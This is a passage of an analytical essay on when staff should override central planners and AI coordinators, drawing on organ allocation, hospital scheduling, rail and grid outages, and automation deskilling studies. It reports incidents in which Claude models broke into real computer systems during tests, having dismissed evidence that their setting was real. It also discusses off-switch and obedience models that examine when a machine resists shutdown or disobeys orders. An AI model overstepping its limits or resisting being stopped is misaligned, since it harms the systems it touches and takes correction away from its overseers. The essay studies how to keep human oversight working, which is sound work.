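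The value of this knowledge depends on when staff use it. Suppose many hospitals have already refused 100 kidneys, and 60 of them will go to waste if the offers continue in order. If bypassing the list reduces that to 20, it produces 40 extra transplants, while another 40 kidneys go to different patients from the ones who would have received them. Now suppose staff bypass the list almost at once, when only five of the 100 kidneys would have gone to waste, and reduce that to three. They gain two transplants and redirect 95 kidneys. (These numbers are invented.)

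Many of the recent bypasses look more like the second case. Yu and her colleagues studied donors who had one kidney allocated in the normal order and the other out of sequence. Staff typically left the list for the out-of-sequence kidney at position 393 in 2020, but at position 28 by 2024. The quality of the donor's organs can't easily explain this, since a hospital had accepted the other kidney in the normal way. Bypassing the list didn't reduce travel either. About 86% of the out-of-sequence kidneys went to a different hospital from the donor's other kidney, and they typically travelled 171 nautical miles instead of 99, so they spent longer on ice.

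The out-of-sequence kidneys also tended to go to more advantaged patients. Of the patients who received them, 29.1% had private insurance, compared with 23.0% of those who received the same donor's other kidney, and 17.1% had not yet started dialysis, compared with 10.2%. Survival did not clearly differ between the two groups. Patients whom the staff skipped may have spent years on dialysis, and their hospitals might never learn that a suitable kidney had been available.

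This comparison includes only transplanted kidneys, so it can't show how many of the out-of-sequence ones would otherwise have been discarded. National figures don't settle the question either. Hooper Lundy notes that the proportion of discarded kidneys rose by 6.8% between 2020 and 2023, while bypasses increased almost ninefold. That is a poor result for a practice meant to prevent waste, but the mix of donors was changing, and discards might have risen further without the bypasses. Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon who worked on the paired-kidney study, told Yu's interviewer that there is "very little debate" about the need for some kind of rescue pathway.

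The government has since tried to bring these overrides under formal rules. In February 2025 the federal health department ordered the OPTN to write a plan for better allocation rules and compliance, and the OPTN (2025) delivered it the next month. HRSA, the agency that oversees the network, describes new compliance reports on all 55 procurement organisations and a draft procedure for hard-to-place kidneys in *A Year in Review* (2026). Since August 2025 a public dashboard has shown patterns of bypassing by organisation. According to HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*, the dashboard also gives reasons why staff might have offered an organ out of order.

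The proposed procedure for kidneys is close to replanning, because staff would supply a new fact and the central system would still determine who came next. In May 2025, the OPTN's kidney committee (2025) discussed criteria under which a kidney could count as hard to place after six hours on ice, among other grounds. The computer would then apply new filters to the list, based on earlier hard-to-place kidneys, before staff made further offers.

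That fact was hard to check. In August the OPTN's kidney committee considered a federal letter warning that existing records couldn't show how long a kidney had been on ice when staff first offered it out of sequence, so nobody could tell whether staff had waited six hours. Even with good records, an organisation could reach the six-hour limit by starting its offers late. The OPTN (2026) board heard that by April 2026 a working group had written a standard definition of an offer that requires electronic records, which should make the wait easier to check. But in January the GAO, the congressional audit office, had found that the health department still lacked detailed plans for the next phase of its transplant reforms.

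A rule for kidneys may also work badly for other organs. In a February 2026 letter, patient groups including the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) argued that bypassing in lung allocation had "largely resolved itself". They objected that officials appeared to have overruled the unanimous advice of the network's own lung committee. Officials, like frontline organisations, can depart from an agreed process without explaining why.

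### Command centres and AI schedules

Some hospitals bring information about beds, patients and staff together in a command centre. Bradford Royal Infirmary in northern England opened one in November 2019. *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and McInerney, 2024) evaluated it using hospital records, interviews and 72 hours of observation. Mebrahtu (2023) compared patient safety there with safety at hospitals in nearby Calderdale and Huddersfield between January 2018 and August 2021. Deaths and readmissions improved slightly after the centre opened, but the rate of sepsis after surgery showed no statistically significant change.

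Covid-19 disrupted all the hospitals a few months after the command centre opened, so it is hard to tell whether the centre caused even the small improvements. The comparison also provides little evidence about overrides, because it covers the command centre as a whole and not particular recommendations that staff followed or rejected.

To judge overrides of an AI system that assigns beds or operating rooms, a hospital would have to log each recommendation that staff rejected, their reason, and the results for both the patient who gained the place and the one who lost it. The second patient is easy to miss because their results appear in a different set of records. For example, a doctor may override the system to admit someone from the emergency department who then recovers well, but the override may also lead to a cancelled operation on another floor.

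Clinicians could improve an operating room schedule without taking anything from another patient by reporting what they know about their own. Suppose a program books 90 minutes for an operation, the average for its type. The surgeon knows that this patient has scar tissue from earlier surgery and expects to need 150 minutes. If nobody corrects the figure, the next patient waits an hour, or the hospital cancels the last operation of the day. If the surgeon reports the longer time that morning, the program can rearrange the whole list. If the surgeon instead swaps two patients by hand, the patient moved earlier may arrive before an intensive care bed is free. The retail merchants who raised profit by correcting an algorithm's forecasts were in a similar position to the surgeon who reports the time. Surgeons may have a reason to exaggerate, though, since a longer booking protects them from running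 late. The hospital can check for this by comparing their estimates with how long the operations take.

### Who gets the spare nurse?

Nurses object to automated staffing because a program that works from patient records can count only the work those records show. Two wards may each have 24 patients with similar diagnoses, but on one a confused man keeps climbing out of bed and a family has just heard that their mother is dying. The charge nurse can see that the ward needs more help, while the program treats the two wards the same. If she can't change its plan, or fears discipline for doing so, she is responsible for care she doesn't have the staff to provide.

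Managers can reply that overriding the schedule doesn't give the hospital more nurses. If two charge nurses claim the only spare nurse, she will probably go to whichever of them asks first or argues hardest. Each charge nurse is responsible for one ward and sees little of the other, so each has the same incentive to exaggerate as the division managers in Alonso and colleagues' model.

The managers' argument is a good reason not to let a charge nurse take the spare nurse for her own ward, but a much weaker reason not to let her tell the program that a confused patient needs constant watching. A supervisor can confirm that by visiting the ward, so it is harder to exaggerate than a general complaint about workload. The program can then compare both wards with the new fact included. If it still sends the spare nurse elsewhere, the charge nurse at least knows that the comparison included her patient's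 need.

The nurse may also refuse another patient because her ward can't care for one safely. Like the signaller with the packed station, she needs to know only about her own ward. But the patient she refuses may have to stay in a bed in the emergency department. Hsia and colleagues found that, on days when a hospital diverted ambulances, a 10% rise in the number of patients on its wards was associated with 5.0% more hours of diversion, compared with 0.7% for the same rise in emergency patients. A full ward can therefore keep ambulances away from the hospital. The nurse is still right to refuse a patient she can't look after, but managers should respond by looking for a bed or a nurse across the whole hospital, so that the emergency department doesn't have to deal with the shortage alone.

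## What if the central plan is wrong or the centre goes down?

The case for following a central plan depends on the coordinator running, having roughly accurate information and working towards the right goal. Any of these conditions can fail, and an override that helps with one failure may be useless against another.

### Four kinds of failure

| What goes wrong | Example | Most useful response |
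|---|---|---|
| The coordinator lacks a fact | Its data don't show that a platform is full | Report the fact and replan, or refuse if there is no time |
| It has the wrong objective | It counts late trains but not the people on them | Refuse the most harmful instructions until someone corrects the objective |
| A fault or attack hits every site at once | A bad software update corrupts all the plans | Stop, and warn the other sites |
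| The centre is lost | The control room has no power | Automatic local protection, then takeover |

A missing fact is the easiest of these to fix, because the coordinator can compute a better plan as soon as someone supplies it. Replanning doesn't help when the objective is wrong. Suppose a program minimises the total delay of trains, and it holds a local train for four minutes because that saves an express five. If the local train has 400 passengers and the express has 50, the hold adds 1,600 passenger-minutes of delay and saves only 250. Giving the program the passenger numbers wouldn't change its plan, because its objective counts only the delay of trains.

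A dispatcher can send the local train first, but the same conflict will come up again tomorrow, and dispatchers elsewhere will face it too. If staff override the program each time without reporting it, the people who could change its objective may never hear of the problem.

The usual objection to local action is that it puts a site out of step with the others. This objection is weaker when a fault reaches every site, because staying in step with a corrupted plan has little value. Stopping before attempting repairs also avoids the mistake at Knight Capital, where engineers tried to fix a faulty program while it was still trading. If the cause is an attack, the attacker may have falsified what staff see on their screens, so the stop should not depend on the system under attack.

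With many sites, somebody is likely to notice a shared fault even if each site is inattentive. Suppose a bad update reaches 40 sites, and staff at each have a 10% chance of spotting it. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one site spots it is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 99%. One alert site could protect all the others if its stop reached them, but so would its mistakes. If each site raises a false alarm on 1% of days, there will be one somewhere on about a third of days. Waiting for alarms from two sites before stopping everything reduces that to about 6% of days and still catches 92% of bad updates. (The figures are invented, and staff who rely on the same faulty data won't notice independently.)

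### The off-switch game

Staff can stop an AI coordinator only if it leaves them the means to do so. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine built to serve a person would do better by keeping its off switch working. Their model has one machine and one person. The machine is considering an action worth *U* to the person, where *U* may be negative and the machine has only an estimate of it. The machine has three options:

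- It can act at once, which produces *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which produces 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which produces *U*, or switches the machine off, which produces 0.

If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options. The person allows the action when *U* is positive and blocks it when *U* is negative, so waiting keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones. This holds even if the machine calculates a 99% chance that the action is good, because the person would block it in the remaining 1% of cases.

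Real people make mistakes. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. The car's task is clear and its passenger is a poor judge of driving. When the machine's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the benefit of waiting is

Δ = σ²*r* − |μ|*C*

where *r* measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and *C* is the chance that the person reverses what the machine would have done alone. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if something random, such as a lightning strike, did the reversing. Waiting pays when the first term is larger, which requires a machine that is unsure of the action's value and a person whose decisions follow that value closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017)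 extended the analysis to any pattern of machine uncertainty and human error, and found that the machine's best choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers can't make a machine safe just by making it as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine that was less certain than its evidence justified had more reason to wait but produced less value. The loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from, and a network coordinator has an enormous number.

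Local knowledge alone can justify an off switch, even for a machine with exactly the right aim. According to a footnote in the paper, the person may have a key fact that the machine lacks, and may know that its chosen action would be disastrous.

The game is an imperfect model of a rail network because the person in the game knows what the action is worth. A signaller knows a good deal about a plan's effects at one station but much less about its effects on the whole line. In the formula, *r* would be high when a signaller stops trains because someone is on the track, and lower when the signaller objects to the order of trains at a distant junction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also leave adding a second person to future work, but a railway has hundreds of staff who may want different things.

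### When the right to stop pays

An invented example shows how often a coordinator must be wrong before it is worth letting staff stop its plans. Suppose a good plan gains 10 and a bad plan loses 200. Staff stop 80% of the bad plans and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. A stopped plan yields 0. Let *q* be the proportion of plans that are bad.

Stopping a bad plan saves 200, and staff do this 80% of the time, so the right to stop saves an average of 160 for each bad plan. Stopping a good plan loses 10, and staff do this 5% of the time, so the right costs an average of 0.5 for each good plan. It pays when

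160*q* > 0.5(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be above 0.5/160.5, or about 0.3%.

Stops also have spillovers. If every stop costs the rest of the network 20, stopping a bad plan saves only 180 and stopping a good one costs 30. The averages become 0.8 × 180 = 144 and 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so the right to stop pays when

144*q* > 1.5(1 − *q*)

and *q* must be above 1.5/145.5, or about 1%.

At that threshold, staff would stop about eight bad plans and 50 good ones out of every 1,000, so about six stops in seven would be unnecessary. A manager who judged the staff by that proportion might take away their right to stop plans just as it began to do more good than harm.

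The right to stop bad plans is not enough if too many of the plans are bad. With no spillovers, a coordinator whose plans are bad more than about 19% of the time does more harm than good, even if staff stop 80% of the bad ones. Staff should then take over if they can do more good than harm on their own.

The right to stop is harder to justify when the coordinator is very reliable. If only one plan in 1,000 is bad and each stop loses the network 20, staff would have to reduce their mistaken stops from 5% to below 0.5% for the right to be worthwhile. But if a bad plan loses 2,000 instead of 200, the share of plans that must be bad for the right to be worthwhile falls from about 1% to about 0.1%. The right is then just about worthwhile even if staff still make mistaken stops at the 5% rate. Staff therefore have the strongest claim to a stop where a rare failure could be catastrophic, provided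 that stopping is itself safe.

The coordinator should not decide whether staff may stop it. Suppose 2% of its plans are bad, but it estimates that only 0.1% are. It would then calculate that allowing stops loses about 1.35 per plan, when allowing them actually gains about 1.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn more generally that a machine overconfident about the value of its actions will be difficult to correct.

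Capable AI models can be overconfident in this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. They were not coordinating a network, but an AI coordinator could make a similar mistake by dismissing a signaller's report because it conflicted with its own data.

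### Orders that the machine's aims can't explain

The person in the off-switch game can only allow an action or block it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives orders and knows what they want, but sometimes gives the wrong order. It compares a machine that carries out every order with one that uses all the orders so far to infer what the person wants, then does whatever best achieves it.

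If the second machine has an accurate model of the person, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and better if the person ever makes mistakes. The whole advantage comes from disobeying, since a machine that follows every order can't do better than the person giving them. People who make more mistakes leave more room for improvement, but the machine takes longer to learn what they want because their orders reveal less about it.

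This result seems to support letting a coordinator overrule its staff, but it depends on the machine's model including everything the person might care about. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, a machine whose model left out some things the person cared about obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a machine that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant things to the model was much less harmful. The machine became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

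The crowded local train is an example of such a gap. Sending it first adds a minute to total train delay. As long as the program treats delay as bad, that choice can never be the best one, whatever weight it gives delay. If the program had to infer the dispatcher's aims from this order, it would have to treat the order as a mistake. The order would make sense if the program included passenger numbers among the dispatcher's possible concerns.

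Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect when the machine's model is incomplete. The machine starts by obeying a number of orders (ten in their simulation). For each order, it works out which aims would best explain that order on its own, then checks whether those aims would have led it to the same action. They nearly always should, so if they often don't, the model is probably missing something and the machine should keep obeying. In the simulation, this test improved results when the model was incomplete and did no harm when it was complete.

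Railways and hospitals could apply the same idea to their records of overrides without changing the coordinator. If no weighting of the coordinator's objectives explains the overrides that experienced staff keep making, managers should look for a missing objective before they blame the staff. This pattern wouldn't prove that an objective is missing, because the model assumes that the person and the machine share a goal. Staff protecting their own area's figures could produce the same pattern.

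Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. On a network, that advice is easier to apply when staff stop or refuse an action than when they substitute another. If a coordinator obeys one dispatcher's preferred order of trains, it may delay passengers whom a different dispatcher is trying to help.

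### Two rail control centres lose power

Power cuts disabled two British rail control centres 16 days apart in August 2026. Both incidents involved conventional systems, not AI coordinators, but they show what staff need in order to take over.

The first power cut hit east Manchester at 13:41 on 6 August, according to Railway-News' *Majority of train services resume across North West*, and affected the Manchester Rail Operating Centre, which controls signals across the region. Rahman's *Our national railways and the perils of hyper-centralisation* (2026) reports that the power was off for only 90 seconds, but the interruption corrupted signal-control software. Engineers took nearly ten hours to repair the damage. The centre had backup power, but Railnews' *Trains return after Manchester power cut* (2026) reports that it did not take over immediately and that Network Rail is investigating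 why.

Rahman writes that all regional trains came to a halt. But *Passengers warned of major rail disruption across the North West today* (2026), a notice issued that afternoon by the infrastructure company Network Rail, describes a partial stoppage. No trains could run from Manchester Piccadilly through to Manchester Victoria and Bolton, but some were running south and east of the city towards Stockport. Nugent (2026), in *When the Backup Fails*, an article that presents the views of a generator supplier, says that signals defaulted to red. If so, the equipment stopped trains without anyone at the centre having to decide.

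A stop of this kind is much easier to provide than a takeover. Over two decades, Network Rail has been replacing hundreds of local signal boxes with 12 large centres. An area that loses its centre may therefore have no nearby box where a signaller could work the points and signals. Staff can authorise drivers to pass failed signals, as in Germany, but this moves trains one at a time and still requires someone who knows where the other trains are.

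The disruption also lasted longer than the fault. Engineers restored the signals late that evening, and most operators ran a full service the next morning, but some TransPennine Express services were still disrupted because trains and crews were out of position.

The second power cut, in Birmingham city centre on 22 August, blacked out the control centre of CrossCountry, a long-distance train company. The signals still worked this time, but CrossCountry had lost the systems it used to track its trains and manage its fleet, and it withdrew nearly all its services on 23 August. Other companies' trains carried some of its passengers.

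Its staff did try to work without them. A company statement in Gaydio's *CrossCountry cancels trains across UK after control centre power outage in Birmingham* says they were using "alternative processes" to operate services safely. Trains between Peterborough, Cambridge and Stansted Airport ran almost normally. Gaydio attributes this to planned engineering work. Staff may already have had a separate plan for that route. Railnews' *CrossCountry trains return after power cut* (2026) reports that elsewhere the company planned a very limited service from about 18:00, mainly towards Leicester and Derby, once most of its facilities were working again. The alternative processes therefore seem to have kept few trains running. CrossCountry (2026) expected a full service the next day.

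CrossCountry's staff mainly lacked information, which is cheaper to duplicate than the train-control equipment that local staff lacked in Manchester. Wolmar (2026), in *The threat within and without*, says that the company's only backup facilities were in the building that had lost power. He also describes a failure of the information displays at London's Waterloo station, where an employee had to look up his platform on a phone because there was no printout. With a printed or locally stored copy of the day's plan for trains and crews, CrossCountry's staff could probably have seen which trains they could start on Sunday morning, though they could not have replanned the whole network.

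Rahman blames these failures on excessive centralisation, while accepting that large centres are cheaper and more efficient from day to day. Two incidents are too few to show whether the old signal boxes were more reliable overall. Hundreds of boxes would probably have more small failures and fewer large ones. A railway could also reduce the risk without bringing them back, by giving each centre a backup that starts in time and a second site where staff can work.

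### Load shedding without a central instruction

A railway can fall back on turning signals to red because a stationary train is usually safe. A power grid can't pause, so when generators can't meet demand, automatic load shedding disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied.

The method works because all the generators on a connected grid run in step, at close to 50 cycles a second in Britain. When demand exceeds supply, they slow down and the frequency falls everywhere. A relay (an automatic switch) at a local substation can therefore detect a national shortage by measuring the frequency of the local supply. If the frequency drops below a preset level, the relay cuts off its block of customers without an instruction from the control room. Engineers set other relays to act at lower frequencies, so the grid sheds more demand only if the first cuts aren't enough.

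Britain's grid used this protection on 9 August 2019, when it lost two generators. NESO's *Power Cut Statement* from that evening says the frequency fell and the system disconnected part of the demand as planned. Its *Power Cut Statement* from the next morning says the other generators raised their output as expected, but the loss was too large for them to cover. Within 15 minutes the grid operator told local distribution companies they could start restoring supplies, and all customers had power again by 18:30.

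Frequency gives each substation something frontline staff seldom have, an up-to-date measure of one condition across the whole network. The relay has no information about which customers most need electricity, so engineers must decide in advance which blocks to cut and at what frequency, much as regulators set the limits for market circuit breakers. A badly chosen setting could cause a fault at every substation that used it. Frequency also reveals only one kind of danger, which is why load shedding could not stop the high-voltage collapse in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

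Reconnecting customers is harder to leave to local equipment or staff. If every distribution company restored its customers as soon as the frequency looked normal, their combined demand could pull it down again. In 2019 the companies had an all-clear from the grid operator, which could see the state of the whole system. In the European blackout of 2006, some companies reconnected customers without that information. A plan for local takeover therefore has to specify who will give the all-clear if the control room has failed.

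## Does an override still work if it is rarely used?

Backup power and a printed timetable won't help staff who have forgotten how to run the service by hand. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants that used conventional control systems rather than AI. Designers automated the tasks they could and left operators with the rest, often the hardest ones. Automation also removed the everyday work that had taught operators how the plant behaved, so they were out of practice when they had to handle the hard cases.

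Bainbridge, a psychologist, thought that operators who rarely took control would lose both physical skill and knowledge. A practised operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and then can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. Knowledge fades because people recall best what they use often. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. In 1983 many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations wouldn't have that experience.

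### Better systems, weaker reserves

If this is right, an override may become less useful as the coordinator improves. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows how this could happen in a model of staff who look for errors alongside an automated checker. When the checker improves, extra skill among the staff catches fewer additional errors, so their organisation chooses to pay for less practice.

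| In Gan and Gan's numerical example | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because the better checker lowers their total expected costs. But they could not then honestly claim that staff would step in if the checker failed.

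Training people after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. If new training takes four periods to have any effect and staff lose 10% of their skill each period, their existing skill must last through three rounds of loss before the training helps. They therefore need to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill the job requires. These figures are illustrative.

### Doctors with and without AI

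The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not others, chosen at random. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

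Chance is unlikely to explain a fall that large, but other changes might. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline. However, the centres' total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more people from the waiting list. The doctors may have been seeing different patients or working faster, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

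There is another reason for caution. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. Either the doctors' decline outweighed the AI's help, or something else had made adenomas rarer or harder to find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study a "contested first signal". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

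A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting drop in the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
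| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate, a 31% fall, is outside that range, although the two studies counted different growths. The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret because these doctors were still learning and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The same difficulty affects a three-year study that the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes as reassuring.

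Both main findings could be true, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers retested them, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is gone. The Polish doctors also did nearly half their examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice. If AI did cause their decline, reduced attention is a more likely explanation than forgotten skill. Control room staff in an outage are like the Polish doctors, because they have just lost a system they normally rely on and expect it to return.

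### Seconds available, minutes needed

Much of the recent research on control staff uses simulators. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task with scripted automation. For half of the students, the automation moved aircraft apart by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided what to do. Both versions missed six of 30 conflicts.

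Students with the more powerful automation resolved about as many of the conflicts it missed, but took 12.1 seconds longer to do so. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum separation in the simulation. The students had all learned the task that day, so losing skills through disuse can't explain the delay. They may have been following the traffic less closely, but Griffiths and colleagues didn't measure this. Professional controllers might do better.

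On railways, automation can weaken drivers' skills and increase controllers' workload. In *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) studied automatic trains supervised by a driver in the cab. From an analysis of drivers' tasks in Sweden, they expect more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill, though they didn't measure whether skills declined. In a Dutch simulation, traffic and network controllers' workload rose because information from the automatic trains didn't fit their existing systems and procedures. Busier controllers have less time to consider whether an override is wise.

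An override can prevent harm only if

*n* + *u* + *a* < *h*

where *n* is the time a person takes to notice the problem, *u* the time to understand it, *a* the time to act, and *h* the time until the harm occurs. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring may have to build up that picture after the alarm sounds. At Landesbergen, engineers had only three to five minutes after the load passed the safety limit, and in Spain they had less than 80 seconds to switch in reactors.

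Simple stops usually have the smallest *u*, so disuse threatens takeovers and substitutions more. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and an automatic response to any failure that develops within seconds. She argued that nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For slower failures, staff can gain time by using responses that practice has made almost automatic.

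### Noticing that the plan is wrong

Watching for rare faults is hard even for skilled and motivated people. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without thinking about them. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

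Automation bias adds to the difficulty, because people who use an imperfect system tend to miss problems it doesn't flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. According to research that Gan and Gan cite, experts do this too, and training and instructions haven't prevented it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff in Catalonia agreed 96.8% of the time with a program that predicts prisoners' risk of reoffending, though only 18% of the people it flagged went on to reoffend. The agreement rate alone doesn't prove bias, since the program may have been right about most of the people it didn't flag.

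*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people step in when it matters most. Participants in Switzerland, mostly students, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Each prediction started from a recommendation by a statistical model or another person. One group had to accept the recommendations, and the other could change them. Those who could change them did so 63% of the time and were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 17.4 for the other group. They were also more confident in their answers.

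Participants changed 60% of the least accurate quarter of recommendations, compared with 64% of the others, and their changes to the least accurate ones were smaller. The difference is small, but a useful monitor would have changed recommendations much more often when the error was large. However, participants received no feedback and had only the same facts about each pupil as the model, so they had little chance of recognising its worst mistakes. This is good evidence against asking people to check a plan using only the coordinator's own data, but much weaker evidence against an override by a signaller who has just heard that a platform is full.

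Experts in real jobs don't always follow the scores they see. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) randomly showed admissions officers at a selective US university one of two scores for each of 19,545 applications. The two models were about equally accurate but often disagreed about the same applicant. Showing the higher score did not meaningfully raise the applicant's chance of admission. Officers may have ignored both scores, so this doesn't prove that they could recognise a bad one. In a more encouraging study that Lee and colleagues cite, child welfare screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

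### The cost of stepping in

A worker who notices a bad plan may still let it run to avoid trouble. Suppose a signaller thinks there is a probability *p* that the plan is bad. Let *f* be the personal cost of following a bad plan, *o* the cost of overriding a good one, and *t* the cost of making any override, such as a difficult call from a manager or a mark against a target. The signaller gains by overriding when

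*pf* > (1 − *p*)*o* + *t*

If *f* and *o* are both 1 and *t* is zero, the signaller overrides when the plan is more likely to be bad than good. If *t* is 0.4, *p* must be above 70%. Yet in the earlier example, where a good plan gained 10 and a bad one lost 200, stopping the plan was worthwhile once the chance that it was bad exceeded one in 21, or about 5%. The signaller would let through many plans that the railway would want stopped. (The personal costs are invented.)

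Targets like the one naviHealth reportedly set its case managers raise *t*, because they count good and bad overrides alike. Logging overrides can also raise *t*. A railway needs a record of overrides to find out what its coordinator is missing, but if managers also use the record to rank or discipline staff, signallers will have a reason to log fewer. Proposed laws against retaliation would reduce this risk to staff. The child welfare example shows that some staff will go to the trouble of seeking approval, but not how many would risk their jobs.

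Managers could instead raise *f* by punishing staff who fail to step in. If *f* is 9, *o* is 1 and *t* is zero, the signaller overrides once the chance of a bad plan exceeds 10%. But the threat of punishment doesn't give staff more time, information or skill. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the worker similarly absorbs the blame to protect the system's reputation. Managers can discipline such a worker for overriding too often and later blame them for letting one bad plan through.

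It is fairer to match responsibility to what each person can see and change. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers, with frontline staff handling individual outputs and developers looking for faults that recur over days or weeks. If a planning system repeatedly sends long trains to short platforms, the signaller should still refuse the next one, but the system's developers should be held responsible for the repeated error.

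### Drills, manual running and staffing

Some regulators already require practice. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep active status. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. They also take an operating test every year. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

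Practice of this kind probably helps, but this is not proven. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Pilots who flew more may have differed in other ways. None of the evidence they review isolates the effect of practice on later unaided detection or shows how long retraining takes to restore it. Practice can also be encouraged without being measured. The US aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often, but government auditors reported in 2016 that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

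Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. On a live rail network, this practice can delay passengers. To use invented figures, suppose that running an area by hand for an hour adds 60 minutes of total train delay in the evening peak, but only five minutes late at night. If 30 signallers each practise for an hour a month, they add 1,800 minutes of delay a month in the peak or 150 at night. Night practice causes much less delay, but it prepares signallers for quiet conditions rather than for the peak. Interlocking would protect the trains from conflicting movements at either time, whereas a grid operator can't safely rehearse a voltage collapse on the real grid.

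Simulators let staff practise emergencies on demand without risk to the public. Gan and Gan cite a review which found that, in medical training, simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. Dispatchers could also practise without disturbing traffic by writing down their own solution to a conflict before they see the computer's. This takes some staff time, but it would also let managers see how well dispatchers decide unaided.

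Counting completed courses doesn't show that training has worked. Britain's rail accident investigators recommended training for all signallers, and in June 2025 the rail regulator told them that the recommendation was closed (Stewart, 2025). The closure doesn't show that signallers now handle failures better. A direct test would have staff work through recorded incidents with the planning system switched off, including some in which the best decision was to leave the plan alone. Planting false advice in the live system would be a poor substitute, since Bainbridge warned that artificial failures make operators distrust the computer.

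Minimum staffing addresses a different weakness, which is that a team large enough to monitor a system may be too small to do its work by hand. Britain's grid control room carries out between four and five balancing actions a minute. If each took 30 seconds by hand (an invented figure), issuing the instructions alone would keep more than two engineers constantly busy. *Command, controlling and signalling*, from Britain's rail regulator, calls for thorough workload assessments as control moves into large centres. Griffiths and colleagues' experiment gives this advice some support. For each point by which students' workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by over 40%. The experiment didn't vary the number of staff, so it can't show how many a control room needs.

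While skill is low, staff can compensate to some extent by stepping in on weaker evidence. In the standard model of detection that Gan and Gan use, the share of errors a person catches is

*H* = Φ(*d*′ + Φ⁻¹(*F*))

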